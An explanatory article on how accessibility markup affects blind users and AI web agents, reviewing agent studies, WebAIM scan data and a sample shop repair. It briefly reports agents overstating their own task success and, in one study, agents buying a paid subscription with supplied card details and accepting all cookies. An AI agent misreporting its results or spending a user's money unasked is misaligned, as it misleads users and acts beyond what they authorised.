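Blind people use AI too. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 40.6% of respondents said they commonly used it for guidance with an online task. But a blind person can't easily follow an agent that clicks with a mouse, or take over when it goes wrong. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues therefore tested whether agents could work more like blind and low-vision users do.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, attempted the same 60 tasks under three conditions. In the default condition, it received screenshots of the whole desktop and could use the mouse and keyboard. In the second, it received the same view but could use only the keyboard. In the third, it could use both but saw only part of the desktop, magnified to 150%. The limit was 50 steps in the default condition and 100 in the others.

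| | Tasks completed | Average time | Mouse and keyboard actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99.1% | 92 s | 73 |
| Blind and low-vision people | 84.6% | 211 s | 179 |
| Claude, default | 78.3% | 325 s | 105 |
| Claude, keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 s | 211 |
| Claude, magnified view | 28.3% | 1,072 s | 306 |

The 28.3% figure for the magnified view is doubtful. It would mean the agent completed 17 of 60 tasks, but according to the paper's text it completed only two, one web task and one multi-application task. An open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, completed 20% of the tasks in the default condition and none in the other two.

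The keyboard-only agent didn't behave much like a blind user. It pressed arrow keys and Tab about 40% less often and typed more than three times as many characters, partly because it used long text commands where people would have navigated to a folder and explored the options. The NVDA screen reader was running throughout, but the agent couldn't use its speech or the accessibility tree, so it lacked the information that makes a keyboard usable for blind people. It could see the screen but couldn't use a mouse.

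Some people have nevertheless taken the drop from 78.3% to 41.7% as evidence about badly built websites. An article on SitePoint, a site for web developers, reports the figures and then explains that when a page's structure is missing or broken, "keyboard users hit dead ends, and agents do too". Its author is an executive at AudioEye, which sells accessibility services.

The experiment doesn't support that explanation, because the agent used the same websites and applications in every condition, so the structure of the pages never varied. The agent found its targets in screenshots, so a missing label in the accessibility tree couldn't have misled it. The keyboard-only condition changed which actions it could take, and the magnified condition changed how much it could see. Also, most of the tasks weren't about websites. Of the 12 that were, the default agent completed 10 and the keyboard-only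 agent completed 6.

SitePoint also says most agents that read the accessibility tree navigate the web by keyboard. In the tools Vardanyan describes, though, the model picks an element by its reference and the software acts on it directly, so the agent doesn't need to press Tab 30 times to reach a button.

The drop is better evidence of how much one model, now more than a year old, relied on the mouse than of how much inaccessible pages hurt agents. To measure the effect of inaccessible pages, researchers would have to keep the agent the same and change the markup. As a follow-up, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues instead suggest giving the agent the screen reader's output and the accessibility tree to see how much of the loss it recovers.

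### What blind users bring to a page

The recordings are more useful for showing skilled users' habits, because good markup can support these habits but can't replace them.

One way blind users find their way through cluttered pages is by remembering the layout. Mulliken (2019), in *Eighteen Blind Library Users' Experiences with Library Websites and Search Tools*, interviewed 18 blind users of American academic libraries by telephone. They commonly said that a page takes a long time to navigate on the first visit. After that, a user can remember, for example, that the search box comes after the third heading and go straight there. One of HeydonWorks' respondents also described building a mental picture of a site's layout.

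An agent often has no such picture, because it remembers earlier visits only if its software stores notes from them. The agent in *Thinking vs. Doing* kept only its three latest observations, so it could forget a page's layout in the middle of a task. But an agent can read a whole page of text far faster than a person can listen to it.

Blind users also check where they are before acting. Participants in the A11y-CUA study regularly confirmed which window or pane was active, and they often paused to let the screen reader finish speaking so that they knew what had focus. The keyboard-only agent did this poorly, and often kept sending commands to the wrong application after a dialog or overlay appeared. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues attribute some of its mistimed actions to the missing screen-reader output. An agent that received the focus state as text might therefore do better, though it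 would still have to check that state before typing.

Blind participants also waited to hear confirmations such as "Saved", "Submitted" or "Added to cart", and sometimes repeated an action to make sure it had worked. This slowed them down but led to fewer premature or incorrect actions. Agents in all three conditions repeatedly completed every intermediate step but left out the last one, such as pressing "Save" or "Apply". Missing screen-reader output can't fully explain this, because the default agent made the same mistake with a mouse and a view of the full screen.

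A site owner can make confirmations easier to notice by marking them up so that a screen reader announces them. An agent may still miss a message that appears only between its snapshots of the page, or accept a false one as true.

Finally, when something went wrong, blind participants selected the right item again or redid the latest step, then carried on. If a shortcut failed, they tried another route, such as opening the context menu when they couldn't reach a toolbar button. The keyboard-only agent rarely made such small repairs. It often repeated a long sequence of navigation steps or restarted the task, which took more actions and more time.

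## How often accessibility trees on real sites are wrong

A skilled screen-reader user can learn a lot from headings, labels and spoken confirmations, but only on pages that have them. The biggest regular check for such features is the WebAIM Million, an automatic scan of the home pages of the top million websites, which WebAIM has published every year since 2019. In the 2026 scan, 95.9% of the pages failed at least one WCAG rule that software can test, and the average page had 56.1 errors (Lancaster and Cutmore, *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*).

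More than half of the errors are about colour, which makes no difference to a program that reads the accessibility tree, so these results don't mean that nearly every accessibility tree on the web is broken. However, the scan can't detect some of the most damaging faults.

### Errors that reach the tree

WebAIM's checker, WAVE, examines each page's DOM after the scripts and styles have run. Six kinds of error make up 96% of what it finds. The 2025 figures below are from WebAIM (2025), and the 2026 figures are from Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*.

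| Error | Home pages, 2025 | Home pages, 2026 | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | 83.9% | None |
| Image without alt text | 55.5% | 53.1% | The image has no proper name, and often nor does the link around it |
| Form field without a label | 48.2% | 51% | The field has no name, or a makeshift one |
| Empty link | 45.4% | 46.3% | The link has no name |
| Empty button | 29.6% | 30.6% | The button has no name |
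| No document language | 15.8% | 13.5% | Names stay the same, but a screen reader may mispronounce them |

Pale grey text on white is hard to read for people with low vision, and perhaps for a screenshot agent. In the accessibility tree it is the same as any other text. In 2025, low-contrast text accounted for 29.6 of the 51 errors on the average page, which leaves about 21. The same subtraction works for the years on either side:

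| Errors per home page | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 56.8 | 51 | 56.1 |
| Low-contrast text | 34.5 | 29.6 | 34 |
| Everything else | 22.3 | 21.4 | 22.1 |

WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) calls the latest rise in errors a significant setback. Low contrast accounts for about 4.4 of the 5.1 extra errors, so the rise was a setback for people with low vision but changed little for anyone who depends on the accessibility tree, which doesn't record contrast.

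The average page also grew, from 1,257 elements to 1,437, so errors other than low contrast became slightly rarer per element. (That is 14% growth in one year. Lancaster and Cutmore give the one-year growth as 22.5%, which is actually the growth since 2024.) The lower error rate isn't necessarily progress, because a developer can lower it just by adding more `div` boxes, and WebAIM warns against relying on errors per element for this reason.

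The 2025 scan is detailed enough to show roughly what the 21 errors were. About 11 were images without alt text, two were form fields without labels, and two were errors outside the six common kinds, which leaves about six empty links and buttons. Nearly half of the images without alt text were inside links, so those links had no useful name either. That makes about 13 links, buttons and fields without a proper name on the average home page. These matter more than the other six or so images to someone trying to complete a task, since a shopper can order a lamp without knowing what a decorative photo shows.

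At least 53.1% of home pages had a fault in their accessibility tree in 2026, since that many had an image without alt text. The share of pages with any error is a poor guide to the tree, because a single low-contrast caption is enough to fail a page and contrast does not affect the tree. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, notes that this share has only fallen from 97.8% in 2019 to 95.9% in 2026, and suggests that a statistician would treat the rise since 2025 as normal variation. But with a million pages, a rise of 1.1 percentage points is too big to be chance. It could partly reflect changes in which sites made the list.

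The errors are also unevenly spread. In 2025, 23.4% of home pages had five errors or fewer, counting low contrast. The average was 19.6 errors on .gov home pages and 71.2 on those of shopping sites, the worst of the 29 categories that WebAIM compared. These errors could make it harder for agents to shop for people, though WebAIM doesn't say how many of the extra errors are low contrast.

Advertising networks were among the strongest predictors of errors, while pages with common cookie-consent tools had fewer errors than average. But WAVE doesn't measure how much a consent pop-up gets in the way. In a comment on WebAIM's post, a reader who helps disabled people use computers said that people who audit sites worry about contrast but ignore these pop-ups, which can take someone with poor pointer control 10 to 15 seconds to dismiss on each new site.

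### Headings are common, main landmarks less so

Most of the errors WAVE detects concern single elements, but WebAIM also records how pages are organised. Most screen-reader users try headings first, and in 2025, 90.2% of home pages had at least one. The average page had about 25.

Heading levels are less reliable. On 39% of pages, at least one heading skipped a level, for example from 2 to 4, though only about one heading in 23 had this fault in 2025. The share of affected pages rose to 41.8% in 2026, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026). A skipped level makes the outline misleading, but a user can still jump from heading to heading.

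Only 42.6% of home pages had a main landmark in 2025. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025) reports 47%, based on a monthly crawl of 17 million sites that includes pages other than the home page. So on most sites, a blind user can't use a landmark to jump to the main content, and an agent can't use one to separate that content from the advertisements around it. These figures give some support to WebAIM's suggestion that people use landmarks less because so many pages lack them.

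Skip links are rarer still. WebAIM found them on 15.3% of home pages in 2025 and 17.1% in 2026. In both years, one in ten was broken, either because the page hid the link from the people who needed it or because the link's target didn't exist.

### Errors that aren't faults in the tree

WebAIM found that 34.2% of form fields had no proper label in 2025. Its checker, WAVE, counts a field as labelled if it has a `<label>`, an `aria-label` or `aria-labelledby` attribute, or a title. If a field has none of these, browsers use its placeholder as the name, so a field that WAVE reports as an error may still have a name in the accessibility tree.

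HTTP Archive's data suggest that this is common. On mobile pages, about 35% of fields got their name from a `<label>`, 25% got it from a placeholder, and 25% had no name at all. So about half of the fields without a better source of a name still had something in the tree. (HTTP Archive also states that 55% of mobile fields rely solely on a placeholder, which can't be right if the other figures are, because they would add up to more than 100%.)

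Some of these makeshift names are clear and others are nearly useless. WAVE reports both as errors, but a tool that only checks whether the browser found a name would pass them.

Labelling has improved over the long run. In its first scan, WebAIM (2019) found that 59% of form fields had no label, though it may not have counted title attributes as labels. By 2026, the share had fallen to about a third. But the average home page now has 6.9 fields, 36% more than three years earlier, so about two fields per page are still unlabelled.

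HTTP Archive reports that 9% of buttons on desktop pages and 11% on mobile pages had no name. More than a quarter of buttons got their name from `aria-label`, and that share is rising. Buttons named this way pass a test for missing names, but their names may not match what is on the screen.

### Why pages with ARIA have more errors

In 2025, home pages with ARIA had 57 errors on average, and those without it had 27. These figures fit Roselli's claim that sites with ARIA are generally less accessible. ARIA use is also growing fast, from about 106 attributes per page in 2025 to more than 133 in 2026. If ARIA caused the extra errors, following OpenAI's advice to add more of it could make pages less accessible.

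WebAIM itself says the errors don't necessarily come from ARIA, because pages that use it are also more complex.

Low-contrast text also counts against blaming ARIA for the whole gap. ARIA can't cause it, because ARIA doesn't change how a page looks, and it must explain some of the gap and probably explains a lot of it. About 79% of home pages used ARIA in 2025. Even if errors of every other kind had all been on those pages, the pages would have averaged only 27 such errors each, which is less than the gap of 30.

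The gap also shrank sharply between 2025 and 2026, when Agiledrop reports 59.1 errors on pages with ARIA and 42 on pages without it. The error count had hardly changed on pages with ARIA but had risen a lot on pages without it. Since ARIA still worked the same way, the comparison seems to depend heavily on which pages are in each group.

Agiledrop nevertheless concludes that "wrong ARIA is worse than no ARIA". That can be true of a particular control, and findings about specific roles are better evidence for it than the averages. WebAIM found that 35% of ARIA menus created barriers because they lacked the markup or keyboard behaviour that menus need. In an example from HTTP Archive, putting `role="presentation"` on a list removes the list from the tree, so a blind user no longer hears how many items it has. About 42% of sites use this role, though many uses are legitimate.

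To measure how much harm ARIA does overall, researchers would have to remove it from a sample of pages and compare the two versions. WebAIM's scans compare different pages, so they can't isolate ARIA's effect.

### Faults that automatic checks miss

HTTP Archive cites a comparison from GOV.UK, the British government's website, in which popular checking tools each detected fewer than half of the accessibility errors. Automatic tools are good at detecting missing information, such as a label, but much worse at checking whether the information on the page is correct.

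The lamp shop from earlier shows how misleading a checker's report can be. The checker would flag the unlabelled search box but would probably miss the fault in "Buy", which can stop a blind customer from ordering. "Buy" is a `div` containing a word, like many harmless ones, so the checker won't report a missing button role unless it detects that the attached script makes the `div` a button.

A name can also be present but wrong. WebAIM found that 11% of alt texts in 2025 were questionable or repetitive, such as "image", "blank" or a file name. Software can detect these, but plausible mistakes are harder to detect. If the lamp shop made its search button by copying the basket button's markup and forgot to change the label, the tree would contain two buttons called "Basket". A checker that only tests for missing names would pass both.

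States become outdated in a similar way. A menu button should have `aria-expanded="false"` while the menu is closed, and a script should change the value to `"true"` when the menu opens. If the developer forgets the script, the tree is correct when the page loads and wrong as soon as someone opens the menu. About 40% of desktop sites use `aria-expanded`, according to HTTP Archive, but a scan of pages as they load can't show how many update it correctly.

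Dialogs have the same problem. The tree should not include the controls behind an open modal dialog, but a tool can only test this after opening the dialog. Some automated checks do open dialogs and menus, but someone has to write them for each kind of control or test by hand.

### Can agents do the testing?

A web agent can open menus and press keys, so it might catch problems that a scan misses. *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on copies of four web applications: a shop, the shop's administration pages, the coding platform GitLab and the forum Reddit. Experienced accessibility testers identified 121 problems, with two people agreeing on each. The researchers then asked agents to report those problems, giving them less help each time.

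For example, one problem was that keyboard users couldn't reach the button for collapsing GitLab's sidebar. In the easiest version, the agent had to check whether that button worked by keyboard. In the next, it had to check keyboard access on the page without knowing which control was at fault. In the hardest, it knew only that the problem was in the broad category "Keyboard". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the chosen problem in these shares of attempts:

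| Category | Control and rule given | Only the rule given | Only the category given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 85% | 46% | 30% |
| Focus | 81% | 31% | 10% |
| Errors and status messages | 68% | 47% | 36% |
| Links | 65% | 56% | 35% |

The other two models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, also did worse with less help. The easiest version is not much use in practice, since someone who already knows which button to suspect can check it by hand. A site owner would want a complete list of problems. When Chen and colleagues asked the agents for such a list and gave them only a category, the agents found between 1% and 48% of the affected elements, depending on the model and category. They also reported many problems that weren't on the testers' list.

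The agents were better at recognising when a named problem was gone. When the researchers repaired each fault and asked again, GPT-5.5 correctly reported no problem in 89% to 100% of cases. Kimi-K2.6 did so in only 69% of the focus cases.

The agents seem to know the accessibility rules but struggle mainly with collecting evidence. Giving them more text from the standards didn't help consistently, and neither did allowing them more steps. They did better on keyboard and focus problems when a separate program pressed Tab through the page and recorded what happened. Newer models may be better at this, but these three couldn't replace a human tester.

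### Is AI-written code making trees better or worse?

AI models now write many web pages. According to Agiledrop, WebAIM's 2026 report lists "automated or AI-assisted coding practices" among the likely causes of the rise in errors. The scan can't confirm this, because there is no reliable way to tell whether AI wrote a page. Two tests from 2026 checked pages that models had been asked to build.

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval* asked eight models to build 32 small items, such as a contact form, a dialog or a shop's home page, without mentioning accessibility. In the May 2026 run, 12% of the 1,280 results passed all the automated checks. GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest pass rate, at 25%.

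Low contrast again accounted for most of the WCAG failures, making up 89.1% of those found by axe-core, a standard checking tool. Missing names, the main fault that WebAIM finds in real trees, were rare. Across all 1,280 results, axe-core recorded 14 failures for buttons without names, eight for links and two for form fields. The pages were short, so comparing them directly with real home pages would be unfair, but the models can clearly label a simple form.

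Microsoft also wrote tests that operate the controls, and these found far more faults that affect the tree. In 130 of 160 dialogs, the background stayed exposed while the dialog was open. In 71, the keyboard focus didn't move into the dialog. In about two-thirds of the results for expandable content, the collapsed content stayed available to at least some users. Groups of checkboxes often had no label, so the tree could contain "Small", "Medium" and "Large" without indicating what came in those sizes.

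About 60% of the 160 shop home pages had a single main landmark, as required, which compares well with real sites. None had a skip link.

Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested larger sites in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*. ("Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to an AI model, with little attention to the code.) They had coding agents build 90 websites: 30 course catalogues, 30 meal planners and 30 travel journals with charts. They ran three checkers while a script used each site, to find errors that appear only after a click or a form entry.

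All 90 sites had errors. The average site had 80.4 faulty elements, of which 62.7 had low contrast and about 18 had only other errors. WebAIM found a similar average of 22 non-contrast errors per home page, though Huq and colleagues used different checkers and examined more than one page per site.

Problems with names, roles or states appeared on 58 of the sites, including all 30 meal planners. In 27 of the planners, some fields lacked reliable names or labels. This is much worse than Microsoft's result for simple forms, perhaps because the planners had many repeated controls for ingredients, quantities and meals. The charts also often had missing names or unsuitable roles.

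On 36 sites, a control's name in the accessibility tree didn't match its visible text. One site's logo was a button that read "EpochHistory, in context" on the screen but was named "Go to course catalog" in the tree. A user who told an agent to press "EpochHistory" would be using words that weren't in the button's name, though that name is arguably more helpful because it explains what the button does.

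Huq and colleagues also asked three blind testers to use some of the sites. The checkers found 25 faulty elements in a travel journal, but the testers reported only two or three problems each. The checkers found 15 faulty elements in a meal planner, and the testers reported between five and ten problems. The site with more errors was easier to use, but three people and a few sites are too few to establish how well checkers predict real difficulties.

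These tests suggest that AI has so far not made trees much better or worse in ways that scans can measure. WebAIM's count of errors other than low contrast rose by only 0.7 per page in 2026, less than we would expect if AI coding were adding large numbers of unnamed buttons and fields. Low-contrast errors rose more, which fits the models' tendency to produce low-contrast text, though people make the same mistake. Dialogs and other changing content are more worrying, because models often get them wrong and WebAIM's scan wouldn't detect the errors.

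AI models can produce much more accessible pages when asked to. In Microsoft's test, basic accessibility instructions raised the pass rate from 12% to 60%, and longer guidance followed by a review of the finished page raised it to 86%. Huq and colleagues also improved results by giving coding agents an accessibility guide, but none of the sites became error-free, and their average score for working as requested fell by 19 points out of 100. A site owner who asks an AI model to fix the markup should therefore check that features such as the "Buy" button still work.

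## Whether better markup makes agents succeed more often

Faults in the accessibility tree matter to agents only if they cause agents to fail. Hardly anyone has tested this by giving the same agent two versions of the same page, one with good markup and one with bad. The few experiments that come close suggest that better markup helps when it removes a fault that was blocking the agent, and otherwise makes little difference. Better markup can also lead agents to click on advertisements they would have ignored.

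### What a sound test needs

The two pages need the same content and look, and the model and the software around it have to stay the same, so that any difference in results comes from the markup.

Researchers should judge success by what happened on the site, because agents often report success when they have failed. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on deliberately disrupted websites and found that they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check what happened. In one task, a page has three similar tables, and the agent must filter the invoices table to show late payments in euros. A program then checks that this table has both filters, that the other two tables are unfiltered, and that the agent pressed "Apply".

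A sound test also needs more than one type of input, because repairing the accessibility tree can't help an agent that never receives it. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the ComponentBench tasks when it received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, but 48.9% with a screenshot alone. Guan and colleagues ran 2,910 tasks with up to four types of input, but they didn't vary the quality of the markup.

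### The closest thing to a controlled test

*Affora* (Gao, 2026) comes closest to testing whether better markup helps agents succeed. Gao is an independent researcher with a stake in the results, having designed Affora, a set of interface components meant to suit both people and agents. In the first experiment, Gao built 60 components, such as menus, dialogs and date pickers, in native HTML and again with each of eight popular libraries of ready-made website controls. The content and tasks were the same throughout. A mid-sized model succeeded 91% of the time with native HTML and between 68% and 87% with the libraries.

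The libraries' controls also behave differently from native ones (some add their options to the page only after a click, for example), so markup alone doesn't explain this gap. Gao separated these effects by repairing components in stages. Correcting the semantics (roles, names and relationships) raised success from 43% to 67%. Also exposing the available choices and the current state raised it to 90%.

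Nearly half of that improvement came from the second stage, part of which goes beyond what blind users need. Leaving a closed menu's options out of the tree causes a screen-reader user little trouble, because the user can open the menu. An agent needs an extra step to open it, and may not recognise that it should.

In the reverse test, Gao kept the markup fixed and changed the look of five components across 16 visual themes. Agents that received the page's structure succeeded 99.5% of the time, the same as with the plain versions. Agents that received marked screenshots succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 94% with the plain versions.

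Results on shops that Gao hadn't built were more mixed:

| Shop and change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Magento shop, fault added on purpose | 15% | 7% |
| Magento shop, same fault repaired | 7% | 16% |
| Magento shop, sound components rewritten | 18% | 18% |
| WebShop, Affora's published rules applied | 8% | 8% |
| WebShop, hidden radio buttons also repaired | 8% | 68% |

The Magento results are the clearest evidence that a markup fault can cause failures, since adding the fault halved the success rate and removing it restored the rate. But agents still failed in 84% of attempts on the repaired shop, so most of their failures had other causes. Rewriting components that already worked made no difference.

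In WebShop, a simulated shop for testing agents, the fault that mattered most by far was the use of hidden radio buttons for product options, which Affora's rules didn't cover. Developers often hide a radio button and style its label to look like the control. If they do this carefully, a screen-reader user can still operate the button. A page could therefore work for blind people and still stop an agent, though Gao didn't test these pages with people.

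Another of Gao's comparisons is relevant to OpenAI's advice to add ARIA. On one set of tasks, agents succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts with the original interfaces and in 45 of 60 after Gao added ARIA and structured data, which is a machine-readable summary of facts about the page. On a harder set, they succeeded in 28 of 33 attempts before the additions and 29 of 33 after. With Affora's redesigned components, agents succeeded in all 60 attempts on the first set, but they did equally well with the original interfaces and a separate file of written instructions. Whether agents get the information they are missing seems to matter much more than how they get it. ARIA can provide a missing name or role, but adding it to a page that lacks something else is unlikely to help.

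Gao ran all of these experiments with small and mid-sized models, in software written for the project, so the results can't show whether the strongest current agents would handle the same faults.

### Experiments that changed more than the markup

In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) found a much larger improvement. They built two versions of a shop with the same products, prices and stock, and tested three models on five tasks, for 300 runs. The full success rate rose from 49.3% on the ordinary version to 89.3% on the "agent-ready" one, and the average number of steps fell from 9.3 to 6.5.

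The agent-ready version had more ARIA labels, but it also had separate data files for the products, pages of supporting evidence, and dates showing how current the information was. The biggest gains were on a task that required extracting product details (23% to 100%) and one that required comparing products (17% to 93%). Data files could produce gains like these even if every button and label stayed the same. Elnaffar and Rashidi call for tests that add one feature at a time. Two people graded the agents' logs and answers, and no program checked the state of the shop.

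Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 149 tasks before and after making the markup worse. They added "noise" to the DOM by splitting up text, changing attributes and inserting hidden or decoy elements. The average share of checkpoints that agents passed fell from about 54% to 50%. Distorting the page's appearance did more damage, lowering it to 46%. Changing some buttons to need a double click, without telling the agent, lowered it to 26%.

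All eight models did worse with the noisy markup, and the stronger ones did not clearly lose less. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest score on the clean sites, lost 2.1 points, while GPT-5.2, which scored much higher on them, lost 5.9. This is weak evidence against the view that capable models will handle poor markup, though these models are now about a year old. The agents received screenshots as well as HTML, so they could often find a control in the screenshot when its markup was confusing. An agent that reads only text might have lost more.

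Agents can also benefit from design changes unrelated to markup. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work from screenshots on paired versions of the same software. The changes in the revised versions included larger buttons, explicit controls for rotating an image instead of dragging, and clearer documentation. Together, the changes raised one model's success rate from 13% to 59%. An owner who improves a site's markup and visible design at the same time could easily credit the wrong change.

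On Mac computers, *Tactile* (2026) gave agents a tool that uses accessibility information. Success rose from 45.2% to 55.3% on tasks in applications with good accessibility support, and from 27.8% to 33.3% where support was limited. The first gain is larger in percentage points, but the relative gains are almost the same (22% and 20%). The two groups also contained different tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence that good markup helped.

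*The Convergence*, from a project called a13i, lists the claim that semantic markup "measurably improves agent task completion" among the things the project tests. It refers to an experiment called EXP-001 but gives no success rates. The project's *How the corpus works* says every experiment will come with its page versions, tasks and raw outputs, but it provides none for EXP-001, so the claim is still a hypothesis worth testing.

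a13i also misdescribes the A11y-CUA study. It reports that agents succeeded on about 78% of tasks on accessible pages and that barriers cut this by half or more. In fact, that study never varied the pages.

### Markup that makes agents click advertisements

An experiment on advertising shows most directly how small markup changes affect an agent's choices. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, copied the website of the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, an Austrian newspaper, including its banners, pop-ups and paywalls. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash using Browser Use, an open-source tool that gives models the page's structure. Each model attempted ten tasks, such as taking out a digital subscription or summarising the sports news, ten times each, for a total of 300 runs before the follow-up experiments. They also tested OpenAI's Operator, which works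 from screenshots.

In the tasks that could lead to a subscription, the agents clicked a strip at the bottom of the screen or the "Subscribe" link in the header. They never clicked the banners at the sides, which led to the same subscription page. When Nitu and colleagues removed the strip, every agent used the header link in every run. They then changed the side banners, with ten runs per model for each version:

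| Side banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image inside a link | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Order Now" painted into the image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real button placed over the image | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Description in a custom `data-` attribute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `aria-label` or `aria-description` | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Hidden text with `aria-hidden` | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Hidden text with `role="presentation"` | 0 | 2 | 10 |
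| Off-screen text | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Off-screen text is a standard way to give screen-reader users information that sighted people don't see. Here, agents clicked banners with off-screen text in 29 of 30 runs, after always ignoring them without it. Operator didn't click the banners with painted or real buttons, and always used the header link.

The paper's summary also credits ARIA roles and descriptive alt text, but its click counts don't isolate the effect of either. ARIA attributes worked every time for Gemini and never for Claude. Gemini also responded to text marked `aria-hidden`, which browsers leave out of the accessibility tree, so Browser Use must have been passing on text from the DOM. The experiment therefore tests markup in general, and its results may not carry over to tools that send the model only the accessibility tree.

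Text alternatives also helped agents extract information. A 12-second video showed a discount code for two seconds. Only GPT-4o found the code, once in ten runs, because it happened to be on the page while the code was showing. When the researchers added hidden text describing the video, all the agents that read the page's structure used the text and ignored the video.

Nitu and colleagues counted clicks on banners rather than completed tasks. The agents could already subscribe through the header, so the better-marked banners gave them a second way to do it. The clicks weren't mistakes either, since the banners advertised what the user had asked for. The study therefore doesn't show that an agent looking for football news would click on a well-labelled but unrelated advertisement.

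But it does show that good markup makes clutter as readable as content. An image-only advertisement is hard for a text-reading agent to notice. If the advertiser gives it a clear name and a real button, it looks to the agent like any other control on the page. To help an agent tell them apart, the markup also has to label the advertisement as one. None of the versions in the study did this, and its advice to advertisers is about getting agents to click.

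An agent that follows an offer can spend a user's money. One task was to find a contest and sign up for it, using made-up card details from the prompt. The site's only contest required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude each bought the subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini bought it in seven.

### Repairing the lamp shop

Here is the lamp shop's page again, with its main faults repaired:

```html
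<header>
  <a href="/">Lumen Lamps</a>
  <label for="q">Search lamps</label>
  <input type="text" id="q">
</header>
<aside aria-label="Advertisement">
  <a href="/go?id=81">Ad: Smart bulbs, 70% off</a>
</aside>
<main>
  <h1>Arc desk lamp</h1>
  <p>$49, in stock</p>
  <button type="button" onclick="buy()">Buy</button>
  <p role="status" id="message"></p>
</main>
<dialog id="cookies" aria-label="Cookies">
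  <p>We use cookies.</p>
  <form method="dialog">
    <button>Accept all</button>
    <button>Reject</button>
  </form>
</dialog>
<script>
  document.getElementById("cookies").showModal();
</script>
```

The `buy()` script also has to write "Arc desk lamp added to basket" into the empty status paragraph. The accessibility tree changes as follows:

| Part of the page | Tree before | Tree after |
|---|---|---|
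| Buy | `generic: Buy` | `button "Buy"` |
| Search box | `textbox` | `textbox "Search lamps"` |
| Main content | `main` | `main` |
| Advertisement | `link "Smart bulbs, 70% off"` | `link "Ad: Smart bulbs, 70% off"` inside `complementary "Advertisement"` |
| Open cookie dialog | Dialog and the whole page | Dialog only |
| After a purchase | No message | `status: Arc desk lamp added to basket` |

The evidence is strongest for the native button. With one, blind customers can find "Buy" and press it from the keyboard. This follows from how browsers treat buttons, so it needs no trial. Gao's staged repairs and the banners with real buttons both suggest that native buttons also help agents, at least those that receive the page's structure. They should make no difference to an agent that uses screenshots to decide where to click.

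Kulikowski and More also recommend making the mouse pointer change over anything clickable, which they call a strong signal to agents. That might be enough for an agent to find the old "Buy" box, but it wouldn't help a keyboard user.

The **search label** should save blind customers some of the time they lose to unlabelled forms. The evidence that it helps agents is weaker. Gao lists naming every control among the rules with measured support, but gives no separate figure for labels on form fields. Labels probably matter more where an agent can't easily guess what a field is for, as on a form with separate billing and delivery addresses.

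The page already had a **main landmark**, so the repair doesn't change it. Landmarks help some blind users, though few try them first. None of the experiments above tested how landmarks affect agents. Agent software could use a main landmark to put the main content first or to shorten everything else, but the landmark is unlikely to have much effect if the software doesn't use it.

There is no direct evidence that labelling the advertisement helps blind users or agents, but the old accessibility tree gave them almost nothing to identify it by. The repaired page puts the label in both the region's name and the link text, because either could get lost. A blind user who opens a list of links may hear only the link's name, and a tool that keeps only interactive elements would drop the region's name, so "Ad" in the link text covers both cases. Many site owners will have little reason to add these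 labels, since they earn money when visitors click.

The **cookie dialog** now opens as a modal dialog, so the browser moves keyboard focus into it and makes the rest of the page inert until it closes. This should help blind users, since dialogs that work poorly are among their worst problems. In Gao's component tests, agents succeeded in all three attempts with a native dialog and in 16 of 24 with the libraries' dialogs. These are too few attempts to prove much.

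Evidence from agent software is less encouraging. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) rewrites the accessibility trees of desktop applications before the model receives them. The success rate was 13.4% with only the part that detects modal dialogs, compared with about 15.6% with the plain tree and 20.7% with the full system. Telling a model about a dialog may therefore not be enough, although a web page that makes its background inert does more than that.

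An inert background also has a drawback, because an agent that receives only the tree can't read the lamp's price until it has responded to the cookie dialog. A small notice that covers nothing would be better for everyone. If the shop needs a blocking dialog, it should keep "Reject" beside "Accept all". In the newspaper study, the option to refuse was on a second screen. Claude and Gemini accepted all cookies in every run with an ordinary blocking dialog, and GPT-4o did so in eight of ten. None of them opened the detailed settings.

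The **status message** lets a screen reader announce the purchase without moving the user's focus, which gives blind customers the confirmation many of them wait for. An agent that works from snapshots needs the message to stay on the page, but many sites use "toasts", messages that disappear after a few seconds. In Gao's tests, agents succeeded in 8 of 24 attempts at tasks involving the libraries' toasts, and in 2 of 3 attempts with the native version. The shop should leave its message on the page until the customer does something else.

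### What to fix first

A site owner with limited time should start with whatever stops people from finishing the main task. In the lamp shop, that means fixing "Buy" first, then the dialog that covers it. The search label takes a minute to add and has no real drawback. Adding ARIA to controls that already have the right role and a clear name wastes time and could introduce errors.

Running a checker isn't enough, because even Affora's rules, written with agents in mind, missed the fault in WebShop that mattered most. It is better to try buying a lamp, first with only a keyboard and a screen reader, and then with a few different agents. The owner can confirm the result of each attempt in the basket or the order database instead of relying on the agent's report. Each attempt needs repeating, because the same agent can succeed once and fail the next.

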